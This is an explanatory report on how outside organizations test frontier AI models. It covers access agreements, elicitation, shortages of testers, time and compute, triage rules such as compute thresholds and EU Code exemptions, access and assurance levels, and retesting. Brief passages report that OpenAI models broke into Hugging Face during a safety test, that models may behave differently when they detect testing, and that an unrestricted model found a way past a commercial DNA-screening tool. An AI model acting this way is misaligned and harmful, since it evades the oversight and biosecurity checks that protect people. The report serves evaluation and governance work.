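# Strategies for stretching scarce external AI testing capacity

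## External testing of AI models and what limits it

External testing of an AI model is testing by an organization that did not build it. It mostly covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or working with biological viruses, and for bad behavior, such as lying or taking actions that nobody asked for. Some also examine a company's safety procedures. Developers also run such tests on their own models, and the results help them decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions.

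Evaluators, the organizations or people that carry out external tests, supplement a developer's own testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's safety claims or add evidence to them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, similarly says that company staff assess what a model can do and how well its protections work, and that outsiders may supplement either stage. Evaluators tend to want to do more than check a developer's claims, and above all they want the freedom to choose their own questions.

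Nonprofits do much of the external testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what models can do on their own, SecureBio tests for biological knowledge and skills that could help someone cause harm, and Transluce studies behavior such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Among commercial firms, Vals AI builds tests for particular industries, EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations, and the defense contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Governments also have their own institutes, and nine countries and the European Union cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026).

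### How one test runs

A test begins with an access agreement, which sets what the evaluator may see, for how long, and what it may publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes one such agreement. Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of OpenAI models, at least one of which is for internal use only, and may read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. It also approves each participating Transluce employee and decides on every request for further access.

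Next, the evaluator receives the model, often in several versions. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organizations in June 2026, and had access to several checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of development. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version, which had no trained tendency to refuse. Evaluators ask for such versions because a determined user may get around the safeguards, and the test should show what the model can do without them.

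Testing also depends on elicitation, which is work on prompts, tools and settings to bring out the most a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill or only because the prompt was poor, and an evaluator who cannot tell which will understate the danger. OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to get the best out of GPT-5.6 Sol and let SecureBio choose its methods.

A harness (the software that runs a model through its tasks) records what the model does. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four sets of hard biology questions and compared its scores with those of PhD-level experts. On one set, World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, the model scored 68%, about nine percentage points above OpenAI's previous flagship. Three other benchmarks consisted of whole jobs, such as rebuilding published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about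 them, where the model recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

Evaluators cannot learn from scores alone how a model got its answers, so they also question the model by hand and read transcripts, the full records of what it wrote and did. SecureBio's virologists and molecular biologists questioned the railfree version this way. They found it a real help to experts on work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, though it still needed human judgment.

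A small team can have more material than it can read. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety test. Three outside researchers examined the incident and had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

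Terms for the last step, the report, differ a good deal between evaluators. SecureBio shows its draft to the developer, then publishes its own account alongside the company's. The developer may point out confidential business information but may not remove unfavorable results. Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about the internal-only models. Apollo Research, which works at OpenAI under a separate agreement, can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

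### Four limits on capacity

Testing requires skilled people, time before release, a computing budget and access to the model, and having more of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

Few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen evaluation organizations worldwide. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them, or know people who do. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, so they have probably crossed paths with the industry during their careers. The same organizations also serve several customers at once. For example, SecureBio and EquiStamp both belong to a consortium that will monitor chemical,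 biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI for the European Commission over three years.

External testers have little time because most tests fall between a model's completion and its release. According to the July 2026 Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers now get days where they used to get weeks. NPR reported that OpenAI later agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model. SecureBio narrowed its plans and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

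The computing budget matters more as tests grow longer. A model uses far more computing to work through a long task than to answer a question, and evaluators repeat runs because results vary. SecureBio ran World-Class Bio at least ten times for each model. Test material can also be expensive. Frontier models already score so high on routine hacking tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. EquiStamp received a request for a harder version, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's head, told Axios that his firm would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, in addition to the cost of running the test.

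Developers control access more directly than any other limit on external testing. Evaluators often reach a model through a single endpoint, a network address to which their software sends requests. Axios found that several testers may share one endpoint with a cap on requests, and run out before they can finish a large evaluation. Even unlimited requests would not reveal every risk. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued in comments on draft European Union rules that some risks can be found only with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and to the systems that run it.

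Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks limited access causes the other shortages. He told Axios that companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them, and that this leads to short windows, restricted endpoints and costly benchmarks. He is surely right about time and endpoints, since the developer sets both. His account explains other shortages less well, because the exploit market sets the price of an unpublished flaw and an agreement with OpenAI does not increase the number of virologists. Illinois will require compliance audits of large developers from 2028, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but even a legal duty to admit outsiders would leave both of those shortages in place.

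### Money and staff in 2026

Funding for external testing began to grow quickly in 2026. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). The figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years. Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round.

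Staff numbers have also grown, though at METR much more slowly than funding. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff when CNBC wrote about it. SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026).

METR's output gives some idea of what a team of that size can do. Its *Featured Research* lists six projects with developers between October 2025 and August 2026, most of them reviews of company risk reports or investigations of company systems. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds evaluations of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These lists suggest that METR does a handful of joint projects a year alongside its own research, though they may be incomplete.

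Published figures for the work that goes into a single assessment vary widely. They can be compared in tester-weeks, each being one person's work for one week. The three Hugging Face investigators had six days on site, which makes 18 working days, or a little under four tester-weeks, not counting any work they did elsewhere. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes assigning six people to OpenAI for four months, or about 100 tester-weeks. The investigators looked into one incident, while Apollo's evaluators will work inside the company and study training, evaluations and internal use.

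A test also costs more than the evaluator spends on it, because developers often supply the computing. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but has accepted access and tokens (the units companies use to meter model use) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

### Coverage, depth and independence

Coverage is the share of models, versions and risk areas that receive any external test. GPT-5.6 Sol was well covered. SecureBio tested it on biology, METR tested its ability to act on its own, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records tests for strategic deception and sabotage. Versions are easier to miss. SecureBio had several checkpoints of the model but reported only on the likely launch version and its railfree counterpart, for simplicity.

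Depth is how likely a test is to find a serious problem if one exists, given the testers' time, access and skill. In one of SecureBio's tasks, the model had to design genetic sequences that slip past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The launch version refused outright. The railfree version found a known but inconvenient way past one commercial screening program on most attempts. An evaluator with access to only the launch version would have seen the refusal and learned nothing about the model's skill at the task.

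More staff and time do not always make testing more thorough. Some models detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research also told NPR that results are hard to generalize to settings the evaluators did not test.

Independence is the evaluator's freedom from the developer in money, access, choice of method and publication. An evaluator may be independent in only some of these respects. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides what else they can see. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, but the payment never depends on the results. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio published its finding that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

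### The arithmetic of capacity

A simple identity connects the number of models with the work of testing them:

**tester-weeks needed = models × risk areas × weeks per test**

Testing every model in every risk area takes W tester-weeks, where W = models × risk areas × weeks per test. "Models" includes every version that needs its own test, and "weeks per test" is the average number of tester-weeks for one model in one risk area. S is the number of tester-weeks that evaluators can actually supply. When S is smaller than W, evaluators who keep each test at its planned length can cover only a share S/W of the combinations of model and risk area. They can sacrifice depth instead and test every combination, which shortens the average test to S / (models × risk areas) tester-weeks.

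The identity measures total work but leaves out calendar time. Twenty business days of work fit into a four-day window only if five times as many people work at once and the work can be divided evenly among them. The identity also assumes that nobody repeats a test. When two evaluators examine the same model for the same risk, that combination takes twice the work, although the second result has some value as a check on the first. Computing and access are not in the identity either, but they affect how thoroughly a model can be tested in each tester-week.

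The main proposals for stretching capacity either lower W or raise S.

| Strategy | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only the riskiest models | Models | Evaluators skip or postpone the rest |
| Varying the depth of tests | Weeks per test | Low-risk models get short tests, high-risk models long ones |
| Sharing test suites and results | Weeks per test | Evaluators reuse tasks and avoid repeating each other's work |
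| Using AI agents as testers | Weeks per test | Computing replaces some human labor |
| Pooling money and staff | Supply (S) | A common fund pays for more testers |
| Companies and evaluators testing together | Weeks per test | Evaluators build on the developer's tools and staff |
| Joint tests by government institutes | Models and risk areas per institute | Institutes divide the work among themselves |
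| Licensing commercial auditors | Supply (S) | More firms enter the field |

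## Choosing which models receive external tests

Evaluators can reduce their total work by leaving some models untested. Triage means using a rule to decide which models to test first, more deeply or not at all. It saves effort only if applying the rule takes much less work than a test, so most rules rely on something easier to measure than how dangerous a model is. Laws, company commitments and evaluators' own practice draw on six measures.

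| What the rule measures | Who measures it | When they know it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; outsiders can only estimate | Before training starts | It misses models that achieve more with less computing |
| Company revenue | The developer's accountants | After the year ends | It misses capable models from small or young companies |
| Dangerous capability | Usually the developer | Once a trained version exists | Weak elicitation makes a model look harmless |
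| Closeness to the best models | Anyone who can run general benchmarks | Usually after release | It misses models with one dangerous skill |
| Number of users | The company that serves the model | After release | It misses models that a company uses only internally |
| New model or update | The developer | Before each release | A small change can bring out a new skill |

Some of these rules determine which companies have legal duties, and others determine which models an evaluator spends its time testing. A frontier AI law can therefore cover a model that receives no external test.

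### Training compute and company revenue

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate it in advance from the hardware and running time they plan to use.

The European Union's AI Act uses compute to identify "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's text of the Act, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that developers may contest this presumption. They then have to make the case that their model lacks such capabilities. The Commission can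 also designate a model whatever its compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

California, New York and Illinois set a higher threshold. Most of their duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had, together with their affiliates, $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to WSGR Data Advisor. California counts operations used in later fine-tuning as well as in the initial training, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

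Revenue is easy to verify but has little to do with what a model can do. A start-up could train a very large model on investors' money and stay outside most of the rules until the year after its revenue passed the threshold. California's lawmakers raised that threshold from $100 million, which favors such companies. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped independent audits planned from 2030. They made these changes to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

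Passing the Illinois threshold will eventually trigger a compliance audit, but it does not by itself require external testing of a model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the report must cover the extent of any involvement by outside evaluators. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

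Outsiders have trouble checking whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimated the compute for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, a ninefold range. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which leaves open whether that model crossed the American threshold.

A more serious problem is that ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

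Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then post-train it to improve its reasoning and its performance on particular tasks. Until around September 2024, pre-training typically used 100 times as much compute as post-training. New post-training methods then let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers could match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, which reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million.

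A training compute threshold anywhere between the totals for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have sent GPT-4.5 to evaluators and exempted GPT-5. Epoch AI gives no exact totals, so the case does not show that GPT-5 fell below either legal threshold. Epoch AI also expected compute to rise again with GPT-6. Still, even one such reversal among the most capable models is a serious mistake for triage, because the exempted model is the one evaluators most need to test.

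It is also unclear what belongs in the total. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model that wrote training data for it. For a distilled model (a smaller model that a developer derives from a larger one), the Commission's guidelines do include the larger model's compute when determining whether the distilled model counts as general-purpose.

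A fixed training-compute threshold saves less testing work as more models cross it. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. On current trends, Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, or nearly 60 new ones a year. If one person spent 20 business days on each of four risk areas for every new model, testing them would take over 900 weeks of work a year.

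### Capability and closeness to the best models

Capability is much closer to what evaluators care about, but someone has to measure it before a rule can use it. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the measuring to developers. Its members set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could substantially help someone develop biological weapons. The Forum considers outside assessment "particularly valuable" for models near or past a threshold, and for new kinds of safeguards. For models far below a threshold, an outsider may only need to confirm selected parts of the developer's own work.

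This is a sensible way to use scarce time, since a test matters most where its result could change a decision. But it depends on the developer's own estimate of how far the model is from the threshold. If company staff elicit the model's capabilities poorly, they will place it too far below the threshold, and the evaluators most likely to notice the mistake will never see the model.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes how the British government's AI Security Institute chose models to test in its first year. Without waiting for capability results, the institute looked for systems likely to match or surpass the best general performance of the time, using training compute as one predictor. It acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems. Besides considering risk, it also wanted to test the models from which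 it could learn the most about where the field was heading.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Both thresholds rise as models improve, so nobody has to revise them.

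If external tests go to every model that outperforms the best model of a year ago, the number of models selected depends on how fast the field is progressing. Few models qualify when progress is slow, because last year's best is nearly as good as today's. Fast progress brings many more models into scope, at a time when evaluators already have the most new behavior to study.

An appendix to the paper also considers models trained on specialized data, which might have dangerous skills in one field despite poor general scores. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any one of which would trigger an audit. Regulators with technical knowledge could also quickly exempt models that a crude rule had caught by mistake. The paper explains that laws use compute and revenue despite their flaws because such proxies are easier to administer and companies can predict whether the rules will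 apply to them.

The Forum's approach would select a model that is mediocre in general but very good at virology, provided that the developer had tested it on virology. The AI Security Institute's early rule and the one-year definition would probably both miss it.

### Users and updates

A flaw can do more harm in a model with more users, even if the model is no more capable than its rivals. Evaluators cannot use user numbers to choose among unreleased models, because they would have only forecasts. User numbers also don't cover models that a company keeps for itself, such as the internal model in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI. Nobody has a full count of users for models that people can run on their own machines. User numbers are therefore more useful for deciding which released models to test again.

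Exempting updates could save a lot of work, since developers change their systems constantly, but it is hard to tell which changes matter. The AI Security Institute listed several that could justify a new test, including access to web search, fine-tuning for a particular field and the ability to handle longer inputs. It also listed advances made elsewhere. If another company releases better software for running AI agents, an old model may become more capable without any change by its developer.

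Evaluators may not hear of an update until it is already in use. Brundage and colleagues mention one partial remedy, a project called stampr-AI, which monitors models from outside for changes in their "fingerprints". This automated screening can show that something has changed, but people still have to decide whether the change warrants a test.

### The Code of Practice and its two exemptions

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, combines several of these measures. Companies that sign and comply are presumed to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Besides running their own tests, signatories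 must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for these risks, unless one of two exemptions applies.

One exemption covers a "similarly safe or safer" model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, describes this as a model "already proven comparably safe". The text of the Code asks for less than proof. The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model" and must satisfy three conditions:

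- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behavior or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially.

The exemption requires the benchmark runs to meet the Code's elicitation standards and the developer to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It applies to each risk separately, so a model could be exempt from external tests for biology but still need them for hacking. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

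The weak point is the choice of reference model. A model can qualify if it has been through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI. But a model that no outsider has ever tested can also qualify if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 and the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The other exemption applies when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. The search must start early, and the Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example. The developer must also promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. A developer that uses this exemption must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

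A shortage of evaluators thus weakens the rule that should create demand for them. The Code's strict definition of independence makes a shortage more likely, because it excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially, operationally or in management. Developers must give evaluators adequate time, access and computing power, but the Code doesn't set a fee, so a search for evaluators could fail because the pay was too low.

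A developer can also use the exemptions one after the other. Suppose it finds no evaluator for one model, completes the rest of the assessment and sends its report to the AI Office. That model can then serve as the reference for the next one, and neither will have had an external test before release.

Access after release partly closes this gap. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This duty still applies when a signatory has searched for external evaluators and cannot find them, but not when the model qualifies as "similarly safe". In the example, outsiders could examine the earlier model after its release but would have no right to access the later one.

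### Selection by consent

The Code binds only companies that sign it, and Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed. Where no rule applies, evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with evaluators. Google DeepMind has also worked with outside evaluators but has published less about the arrangements, and Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent.

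Evaluators choose among models from cooperative developers by weighing how risky each system seems and how much they would learn from testing it, for instance through a new kind of access. But these models are not necessarily the most dangerous, and choosing well among them does not get other developers' models tested.

Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its weights, so evaluators can test it without permission or a cap on requests and can try to remove the safeguards themselves. By then everyone else can do the same, and the developer cannot take the model back. Testing before release still requires the developer's consent. OpenAI gave it for its gpt-oss model, when outside reviewers commented on early drafts of the risk assessment, including work on fine-tuning the model to increase dangerous capabilities.

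*Frontier AI Auditing* mostly leaves open-weight models aside because they raise different problems of access and oversight. That is a large omission from a rule for choosing which models to test. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Some open-weight models would therefore meet the one-year test for frontier performance in *Frontier AI Auditing* but fall outside its main proposals.

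The gap is wider for Chinese models. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that had been externally tested before release, although a risk framework from Shanghai AI Lab mentions third-party auditing. Chinese law restricts some transfers of data abroad, and US export controls and investment reviews can block exchanges in the other direction. Foreign evaluators can download open-weight Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 after release, but for closed models they have only the access that the developer offers to the public.

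### Developers that stay below the line

Developers could plausibly try to stay under any published threshold. A company could move work into a kind of computing that the rule does not count, measure an early checkpoint before post-training has improved it, or split a large change into several small updates. The change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 shows how far compute can fall without a loss of performance, but it is not an example of deliberate avoidance. Epoch AI attributes the fall to competition and lack of time, not regulation.

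The laws already block some of these routes. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning, and the European Commission can designate a model regardless of its compute. Developers' own measurements are harder to police. The Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as a date or a stage of development. But the developer chooses the trigger points and runs the tests, which don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations.

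Event-triggered tests leave developers less control over timing, because a company can postpone a benchmark more easily than it can choose when an accident happens. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews after major changes, such as new releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between. However, a test triggered by an incident comes after the harm and often depends on the company to report what happened.

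Random tests would make avoidance risky even when nothing has gone wrong. If evaluators randomly tested one in ten releases below a threshold, a developer that kept one model below it to avoid testing would have a 90% chance of succeeding. If the developer did this with seven models, evaluators would have a 52% chance of testing at least one.

Random draws would also show how often the triage rule fails, which no other method here can do. The estimate would be rough at first. If evaluators tested 20 randomly drawn models and found no serious problem, up to 14% of models below the line could still have one, at 95% confidence, even if the tests never missed a problem. Those 20 tests would also take time away from models that look more dangerous.

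Drawing models at random for external testing achieves little if developers can refuse. For unreleased models, developers would need to be legally required to take part or to have firmly committed to it before the draw. Open-weight models are the easiest place to start because evaluators can test them without permission.

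## Choosing how deeply to test each model

Evaluators with a fixed staff can also test more models by giving most of them a short test and saving long tests for models that seem to need them. This lowers the average number of weeks per test without leaving any model out, although short tests miss more than long ones.

### A cheap screen and a long test

In a staged test, every model first goes through a screen, such as a few days of automated benchmarks or a run with an auditing agent (an AI model that probes another for bad behavior). Before the screen, evaluators choose a trigger for further testing, such as a score near that of human experts or a large gain over the developer's previous model. Experts then test only the models that reach the trigger, spending weeks on elicitation, manual questioning, and reading transcripts.

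If a screen takes c weeks, the expert test takes L weeks and the screen flags a share f of the models for the expert test, testing takes an average of c + f × L weeks per model. That is less than L as long as f is below 1 − c/L. A screen that takes a tenth as long as the expert test therefore saves work unless it flags at least 90% of models. Almost any quick screen saves work, so the choice of screen depends mostly on its errors.

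In a staged test, experts examine only the models that an initial screen flags. They can correct a false alarm, a result that makes a model look more dangerous than it is, with a few weeks' work. But if the screen fails to detect a dangerous capability or behavior (a false negative), the model leaves testing and nobody corrects the error. The chance of finding a real problem is the chance that the screen flags the model multiplied by the chance that the experts then find the problem, so better experts cannot make up for a poor screen. This is a good reason to set a low threshold for flagging models and accept many false alarms.

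A team that is short of staff, however, and can run only three long tests a quarter will be tempted to test just the three highest-scoring models. A model that would have been tested in a quiet quarter may then not be tested in a busy one. Evaluators who do this should at least report how many models reached the trigger but didn't get an expert test.

A screen is also likely to use the public version of a model, because it is the easiest to obtain. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a public version can hide what the model can do. Caps on requests may also leave evaluators with too few answers for a statistically significant result. Evaluators can uncover what the safeguards hide by testing a version without refusals, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the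 developer of a closed model can supply such a version.

### Levels of access

The same paper sorts external tests into three levels by how much access the developer gives evaluators. The levels are defined by access to the model, information about it and, less strictly, time.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might suit | What they can conclude | What they cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
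| AL1 ("black-box") | Prompts and answers, sometimes with the chain of thought; minimal information | Minor updates and low-risk models | That a dangerous capability or weakness exists, if they find one | With high confidence, that it is absent |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | A limited view of the model's internals; substantial information | Significant jumps in capability | How capable the model is, with less error, and where its weak points probably are | What further training could bring out |
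| AL3 ("white-box") | A full view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune; comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result | The most accurate estimate of the risk | That the model is safe in every setting |

At AL1, one success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but repeated failures may only mean that the prompts were poor. Evaluators can learn more from failures if the developer gives them a version without refusals and switches off its filters, which AL1 does not rule out.

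AL2 can include log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Evaluators can use these to measure how close the model came to a correct answer, instead of asking the same question many times and counting the correct responses. At AL3, evaluators can fine-tune the model on relevant material and see whether a skill emerges that prompting did not reveal. Evaluators who read the company's own test results and methods can also look for what the company missed.

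Real agreements don't always fit one level. Transluce will be able to read safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs at OpenAI. That is a lot of information, but the model access Transluce describes, which includes raw chains of thought, looks closer to AL1.

The time evaluators get varies just as much. Charnock and colleagues found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. They report that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again.

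Deeper tests also take up the developer's staff time. Somebody at the company has to set up secure access and supervise the evaluators, and the people who know how may be busy. Deeper tests also create security risks, because log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think measures common in other industries can probably handle both problems. They suggest standard terms, which reduce negotiation, and a company liaison to coordinate each evaluation.

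They also match their levels to the EU Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. In their reading, AL1 corresponds to current best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. A developer could therefore argue that black-box access satisfies the Code for a minor update.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a company deserves. They differ from access levels, which describe what evaluators can do with a model.

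- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. Their conclusions hold only if that information is right.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. They can draw conclusions about risks across the company, including from models that it uses only internally, but still have to take some things on trust.
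- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take fewer assumptions for granted and to examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. They still cannot exclude serious deception by the company.
- **AAL-4** would let them exclude it.

Brundage and colleagues want all frontier developers to start with AAL-1 and those with the most capable models to reach AAL-2 soon. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. No audit available today could therefore rule out that a company had deceived its auditors about something important.

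Deep access to a model does not by itself provide high assurance. An evaluator could fine-tune a model and study its internals for a month and still have only the company's word that the company will release the same model with the same safeguards. If a company has weak internal controls, reading its records and interviewing its staff may add more assurance than another month of studying the model.

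### Retesting after an update

Every test result applies to a particular version of a model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Repeating the full test after each change would soon use up the time saved by screening. Evaluators therefore need to know which changes could alter a finding.

Whether a test needs repeating after a model changes depends on what the test measured. SecureBio measured both how much GPT-5.6 Sol knew about biology and how often it refused high-risk prompts. If OpenAI trained the model to refuse more, SecureBio would need to measure refusals again but would probably not need to rerun its hardest biology questions. If OpenAI connected the model to biological design software, a new capability test would make sense even though the weights had not changed. Further training on scientific papers could affect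 both results.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. An auditor's written findings might assume that the model's weights, tools and maximum input length stay the same. If the company adds a tool, only the findings that depend on the tools lapse, and evaluators retest only for those. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors can review them in depth at set intervals.

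Testing only what changed is riskier for an AI model than for ordinary software. A programmer can usually trace which parts of a program depend on a given function, but training a model adjusts weights that affect many skills at once. A developer that trains a model to write better code may also change how it answers questions about biology. After any retraining, a short screen in every risk area is a precaution that takes little testing time.

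A series of small updates can also produce a very different model, even if no single update is a material change. Evaluators can catch this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested one instead of its immediate predecessor. To do so, they need continued access to the old version. Charnock and colleagues also recommend such stable access so that other evaluators can repeat a test after an update has replaced the model.

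When a certificate lapses, the company can keep selling the model without a retest unless a law or contract requires one. The company also has little reason to announce the change that ended the certificate, so the scheme works only if auditors can detect changes themselves or the company must report them.

### Fewer questions for the same score

Evaluators can screen a model with fewer questions by choosing ones that suit it. Examiners have long done this with people, using computerized exams that give a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake, so that strong candidates don't waste time on questions they were sure to get right.

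The method relies on item response theory, which places a test taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is:

**P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is three units higher, the chance is about 95%. Evaluators learn most from a question when they cannot predict whether the model will get it right. The information from one question is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 at a 50% chance and about 0.05 at 95%, so one well-matched question gives about as much information as five easy ones.

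Evaluators first run many models through the whole question set to estimate each question's difficulty. They then start a new model on a question of medium difficulty, revise their estimate of its ability after each answer, and pick the next question that will add the most information. They stop when the standard error, which is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, is small enough. After 100 perfectly matched questions, the standard error is 0.2 units, or about five percentage points on questions at the model's level. The same precision would take more than 500 of the easy questions. Real savings would be smaller, because evaluators only estimate the difficulties and rarely have a perfectly matched question available.

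The formula also assumes that all the questions measure one underlying ability. A model with mediocre general knowledge but exceptional skill in virology violates that assumption. An adaptive test could end with a middling score after few or no virology questions and miss a dangerous capability. Using a separate scale for each risk area makes this less likely but requires more questions.

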